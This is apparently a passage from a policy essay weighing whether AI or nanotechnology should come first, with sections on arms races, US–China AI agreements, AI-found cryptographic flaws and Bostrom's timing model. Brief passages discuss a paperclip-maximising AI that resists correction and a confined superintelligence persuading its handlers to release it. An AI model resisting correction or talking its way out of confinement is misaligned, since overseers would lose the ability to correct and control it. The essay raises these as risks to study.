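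The United Nations had already tried something simpler in 2020, during the war in Yemen, when it used software to consult more than 500 Yemenis online about a ceasefire and the peace process. This gave ordinary people a way to be heard, which peace talks between armed groups rarely do. But the warring parties didn't agree to a nationwide truce until April 2022, after ordinary diplomacy. Better consultation can show leaders what their people would accept, but it may not change the leaders' own aims.

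### Amodei's coalition

Amodei is much less hopeful about war than about disease or poverty. He sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will inherently favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He also worries that it will give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground, but describes this and his other ideas for improving government as somewhat vague.

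His main proposal is that democracies should have the best AI, which he called an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hopes that even its rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete.

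Amodei developed the plan in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject the use of AI for repression. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Fearon's reasoning gives this plan some support. If everyone knows who would win a war, the two sides can't both be overconfident, and the weaker one has good reason to negotiate. But the plan is dangerous while the coalition is still building its lead. A rival would then be in North's position, watching South finish its new weapon, and it might attack data centres or try to seize Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The more decisive the rival expects the lead to be, the more tempted it would be to attack, so Amodei's swordsmen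 example strengthens the case against his own plan.

The offer to share benefits has the same weakness. China would have to trust the coalition to remain generous once it no longer needed China's agreement. Chinese leaders might also see the coalition's defensive preparations as plans for an attack and respond with preparations of their own, which would alarm the coalition. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

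The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace research at the University of Notre Dame, warns that a winner-takes-all race could increase the risk of conflict over time. Ryan argues that a closed group of countries can't inspect what happens outside it, and that outsiders have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. He points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections that support it included rivals as well as friends.

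Amodei can reply that a lead does not always provoke an attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. He can also point out that if the democracies slowed down, a dictatorship might take the lead instead. Both replies are reasonable, but the Soviet response began a long arms race that came close to nuclear war in 1962.

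### Would nanofactories make war more likely?

The most detailed warning about nanotechnology and war is *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from the 1990s by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He worried mainly about how quickly self-copying machines could make weapons. In his example, the machines might double every fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour before its rival would have 16 times as many, and one that started two hours earlier would have 256 times as many. Even at one doubling every 10,000 seconds, the rate Drexler calculated for a nanofactory, a day's head start would give a lead of about 400 to 1.

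The lead would shrink once the faster country ran out of materials or energy, but Gubrud thought that country might attack before then. Each country would therefore feel pressure to start building at the first sign that the other had. The pressure would continue even if their arsenals were equal. Tiny sensors could fill the oceans and find the submarines that now make a nuclear first strike risky. Miniature sabotage devices might already be inside an enemy's territory, and a government that found them would have to decide whether they were meant for spying or were the start of an invasion.

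*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005) argues that two things have prevented a third world war: the fear of nuclear retaliation and countries' need for each other's goods. Treder thought nanofactories would weaken both. Countries would trade less if each could make what it needed at home. Inspectors can often detect a nuclear weapons programme because it needs large industrial plants, but a country with nanofactories could design weapons in secret and produce huge numbers overnight. Its neighbours might attack early because they could not tell what weapons it had.

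The argument about trade is the weaker of the two. European countries traded heavily with each other in 1914, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although Germany was one of its biggest gas customers. Countries that no longer needed imported oil would also have one less thing to fight over. Gubrud anticipates this objection and says they might fight instead over the seabed and outer space, which nanotechnology would make easier to exploit.

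Umbrello and Baum think people exaggerate the danger of an arms race. They count only ten countries that have built nuclear weapons and only two that raced without limit, and they say nothing comparable happened with biological or chemical weapons. That is too reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it.

Umbrello and Baum see nuclear disarmament as the main possible benefit of nanofactories. Armies increasingly prefer precise weapons, which can destroy a target without destroying the city around it, but these are expensive. If nanofactories made them cheap, Russia and the United States might feel safe with fewer nuclear weapons. The benefit could be enormous, since smoke from even a limited nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause famine around the world. Umbrello and Baum admit, however, that governments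 would be more willing to use precise weapons than nuclear ones.

Gubrud expected the opposite effect on nuclear arsenals. A country that fell behind in nanotechnology might build more nuclear weapons as its best protection against an enemy with better conventional forces. His prediction seems more plausible for a weaker country facing a stronger one, while evenly matched countries that can inspect each other seem more likely to disarm.

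Umbrello and Baum expect the main harm to come from terrorists and other small groups, who could make powerful weapons and hide them easily. They tentatively expect the military effects to be good overall, because cheap sensors would help governments find those weapons and few groups want to cause destruction on a global scale. But even if most such groups failed, one that succeeded could do enough harm to outweigh those failures.

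AI could reduce conflict in more ways than nanotechnology could, because estimating strength, checking treaties and finding compromises all depend on thinking. Nanofactories would contribute mainly sensors and weapons. This does not make AI safe, though. Gubrud applied his arms-race argument to any weapons industry that AI fully automated, and robot factories could create the same pressure to start first, but more slowly. Whether a superintelligence would protect people from all such dangers, as some writers hope, depends on which technology comes first and who controls it.

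### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI, but they have put very little in writing. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November.

| Subject | What exists |
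|---|---|
| Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | both governments announced them in writing in September |
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | both governments announced it in writing in September |
| Communication between the two militaries in a crisis | a written promise in September to conclude a memorandum |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | a spoken account by an American minister in November |

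China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints China's list of results from September. Its three-sentence item on AI does not define "AI incident". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from the White House. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

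In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

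Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" actions. A drone that chooses its own target might break a rule covering the first but not one covering only the second. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decisions but has little control over them. Nobody can tell from the wreckage of a building whether a person or a program chose to hit it, so each country would have to trust the other's word.

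An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* recounts that in late 2024, Xi and then US President Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That promise is also hard to verify, but both countries have a strong interest in keeping it because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

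Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how dangerously slow their messages were. It ran on teleprinters, a technology already decades old. The planned channel for AI incidents could be similarly useful. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid by mistake, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the attack.

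## Which technology should come first, given the dangers?

AI and nanotechnology might each cause a disaster worse than any problem they could solve. The gravest danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2003) and Yudkowsky (2008) argued that aligned AI should come before nanotechnology, because people could then use it to deal with nanotechnology's dangers.

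### The argument for AI first

Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its dangers whatever they do about nanotechnology. If they build superintelligence first and it is friendly, it can help them stop armies and terrorists from misusing nanotechnology. If they develop nanotechnology first, they have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence anyway. Bostrom concludes that people would run the least risk overall by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

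Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reached the same order by asking whether success with each technology would help with the other. He thought aligned AI would help a great deal with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make AI easier to align. He expected the powerful computers built with nanotechnology to make things worse by letting people build AI they understood less well.

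Bostrom (2009) warned that nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than nuclear or biological ones. Some nanotechnology advocates hoped to build defences before anyone built weapons. Yudkowsky doubted they could, because a weapon usually takes less skill to make than a defence against it. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion. On this view, people would need something cleverer than themselves to design the defence in time.

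### The arithmetic

The numbers here are invented. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 5% chance. Suppose too that aligned AI would remove nine-tenths of nanotechnology's risk, leaving 0.5%. People have to survive both arrivals, so the chances multiply:

AI first: 0.90 × 0.995 = 0.8955

Nanotechnology first: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

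Developing AI first improves their chances by about four percentage points, even though AI is twice as dangerous as nanotechnology in this example. AI's risk doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is the same in both orders, because the 0.90 appears in both lines.

The ranking can change if AI becomes safer while people wait. In this example, developing nanotechnology first would be better if the extra time cut AI's risk to below about 5.7%. The table gives the corresponding threshold for other levels of risk.

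| AI's risk if it comes first | Chance of surviving both, AI first | Nanotechnology first is better if AI's risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.5% | (no reduction is enough) |
| 10% | 89.6% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 89.5% |

The argument for developing AI first is least convincing to the people who worry most about AI. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe should prefer to wait if waiting would reduce that chance by as little as three percentage points, while someone who thinks AI is fairly safe should want it first in any case.

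Delaying AI also doesn't have to mean getting nanotechnology first. Snodin gave nanotechnology only a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI. Even at 2%, nanotechnology would add so little danger that delaying AI until 2040 would be worthwhile if it cut AI's risk from 10% to 9.9%. Fear of nanotechnology was a better reason to hurry AI in 2003, when nanofactories seemed about as close as AI.

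### Speeding up the defences

Choosing which of two technologies to develop first is an example of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed this policy as an alternative to trying to ban whole fields. For example, governments might fund vaccines that work against many viruses and restrict research on making viruses spread faster. Even if they never stopped the dangerous research completely, a resulting weapon would be much less frightening if the vaccine had already existed for ten years.

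In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided risks into two kinds. A "state risk", such as a large asteroid hitting the Earth, lasts as long as people remain in a certain situation, so the total risk grows with time. A "step risk" comes from a change, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared for it. Developing superintelligence sooner reduces state risks, since a superintelligence could deflect asteroids, but leaves less time to prepare for its arrival.

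Bostrom still thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology if its risk would be the same whichever came first. But he acknowledged that if the risk fell over time, it might be better for superintelligence to arrive later, because researchers would have longer to work on alignment.

To add state risks to the same invented numbers, suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and aligned AI would remove it. A delay from 2026 to 2040 would then be worthwhile only if it cut AI's risk from 10% to below about 8.6%. That is still a fairly small improvement for fourteen years of work, but nobody knows whether researchers would achieve it.

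### Can people align AI at all?

AI can produce most of the long-term benefits people hope for only if it is aligned. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also describes a subtler failure, in which the AI creates a world that people think they want but that lacks something essential to a good life.

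He thought that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would keep it. An AI that wants people to do well has a reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. But the paperclip maker would have an equally good reason to resist correction, so the builders of a superintelligence might have only one chance to get its goal right.

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that researchers might perfect powerful methods that were no use for building aligned AI. He was particularly worried about neural networks, because nobody could see how they reached decisions. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers still can't reliably work out what goals a model has. Developers instead test how a model behaves, which is useful but might not reveal how the model would act with much more power.

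Yudkowsky has since turned against building superintelligence any time soon. He once wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, but in March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely. Yudkowsky had earlier objected to waiting for enhanced humans because AI might arrive first, but a lasting ban would remove that objection.

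His change of mind is compatible with the order argument. If AI had a 99% chance of killing everyone, developing AI first would give people a 0.995% chance of surviving both technologies, compared with 0.95% if nanotechnology came first. AI first would still be slightly better, but it would be absurd to choose either order before doing everything possible to make AI safer.

Most AI researchers are less pessimistic. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The answers varied widely, and researchers who build AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects, but 5% is still a very large risk to take with everyone's lives.

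Many current uses of AI don't depend on learning to align a superintelligence. A program that reads breast X-rays has no way to seize power, and a chatbot that sometimes misleads people can still be useful if a nurse checks its advice. AI could therefore do a lot to reduce disease and poverty over the next ten years even if the alignment problem remains unsolved, though the larger hopes for 2050 mostly depend on solving it.

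### Could AI make nanotechnology more dangerous?

Yudkowsky thinks an unaligned superintelligence would probably want nanotechnology for itself. In that case, developing AI first would bring both dangers at once. The 10% risk assigned to AI already includes such a disaster.

The argument for developing AI first leaves out the possibility that AI might become good enough to help people design nanofactories some years before it could defend anyone against them. If AI's own risk were 10% and it raised nanotechnology's risk from 5% to 10%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, below the 85.5% for nanotechnology first. If AI instead removed only half of nanotechnology's risk, AI first would still be better, at about 87.8%.

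So for the argument to work, AI has to help defenders more than attackers, but it doesn't have to remove nine-tenths of the danger. The best recent evidence on whether AI favors defenders comes from computer security.

### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The attack cuts the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>.

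Nobody was using HAWK yet, so finding the weakness early was almost entirely good. But people had trouble keeping up with the model. In the same project, the model took a week to find a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident the attack was correct.

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

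A replacement already exists in the "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

AI therefore helped reveal the danger, but people had already prepared the main fix. The US standards agency began searching for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. If AI had been this good at mathematics in 2014, the same discovery would have been much more frightening. The case is a good example of differential technological development, and it suggests that a delay can help when people use the time to build defences.

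The repair is also slower than the discovery. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order this year moved the US government's deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a National Security Agency advisory, which warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New standards can't protect the information they have already copied.

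AI has also raised a small doubt about the new standards. In November, Anthropic shared a method for attacking module lattices, the mathematical structures on which two of the standards depend. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the method would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Other results from the same research strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice. The group recommends continuing with the new standards while making systems easy to change and developing alternatives.

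These events give some support to the case for developing AI first. The weaknesses already existed, and it was better that companies willing to report them found them before criminals did. But two companies found them separately, so a third could probably find them too. Nanotechnology would also be a much harder test, because a bank can replace its encryption with a software update, but nobody has a tested defence against the self-copying weapons that AI might help to invent.

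### Can people choose the order?

Yudkowsky pointed out that speeding up a technology is usually easier than slowing one down. A single group with enough money can speed one up, but slowing it requires cooperation from most of the people developing it, and stopping it may require nearly everyone. He suggested asking how much people can realistically change the pace of each technology, and then which they would prefer to have first.

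AI's lead has largely settled the question of which technology should come first. Getting nanofactories first would now probably require stopping AI development for decades. People still have some choice about how quickly AI advances and how many defences are ready when it does.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If governments exempted national security, AI research might move into the military, where outsiders would know less about it. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance very suddenly afterwards. A worldwide ban might also require surveillance so extensive that it helped create a dictatorship. These dangers are plausible, but most depend on how people carry out the pause, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely each is.

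He thinks a short pause would do the most good once a system capable of AGI exists but before people use it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. In his model, their progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. A company ahead of its rivals could pause without waiting for a treaty, but he notes that the leaders are at most a few months ahead.

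If researchers wait until the system exists, it might be dangerous to study. In 2003 Bostrom himself suggested that a superintelligence confined to one computer, able only to exchange text with its handlers, might persuade them to release it. Researchers would have to pause development while the system was capable enough for them to learn from it but too weak to escape, and they might not recognise that moment.

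### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, each year of delay would mean around 62 million deaths. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom sides with the people who would die waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and argues that the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because people will die anyway if it isn't built.

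His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

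People can also wait for AI to become safer, and Bostrom calculates how long they should. The table uses his basic formula, which balances the deaths during the delay against the falling risk from AI. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 50% risk becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

| AI's risk if launched now | Best delay if the risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
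|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

If progress on safety is slow, it can be best to launch at once, because people would die during a delay that added little protection. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. Other versions of the model give longer or shorter delays. For example, most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and the best delay is longer when the model accounts for such caution. Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

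Critics object most that the calculation leaves out future generations. Suppose a ten-year delay would halve AI's risk of causing extinction from 10% to 5%, and AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years. The delay would cause about 620 million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the lower risk would save 410 million lives on average. The delay seems too long if only people alive now count. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives them much weight should accept a far longer delay. Bostrom argued in another 2003 paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. He says he set that view aside in his new paper and left it for later work.

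Another objection is that life expectancy is a poor guide to this choice, even for people alive now. A treatment that killed 97% of them at once and gave the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but few people would want a government to impose it. Bostrom's simple formula treats this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Someone who rejects the treatment has good reason to doubt that a high average can justify gambling on superintelligence.

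People alive now also have different interests. A dying patient of 80 might accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades. Bostrom argues that sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. But these people also have children and grandchildren, and many might not want to risk those lives to extend their own.

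Waiting for safer superintelligence would be much less harmful if researchers found treatments for ageing without it. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for safer AI would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Research on ageing with today's biotechnology could therefore save lives directly and give people more time to make AI safe.
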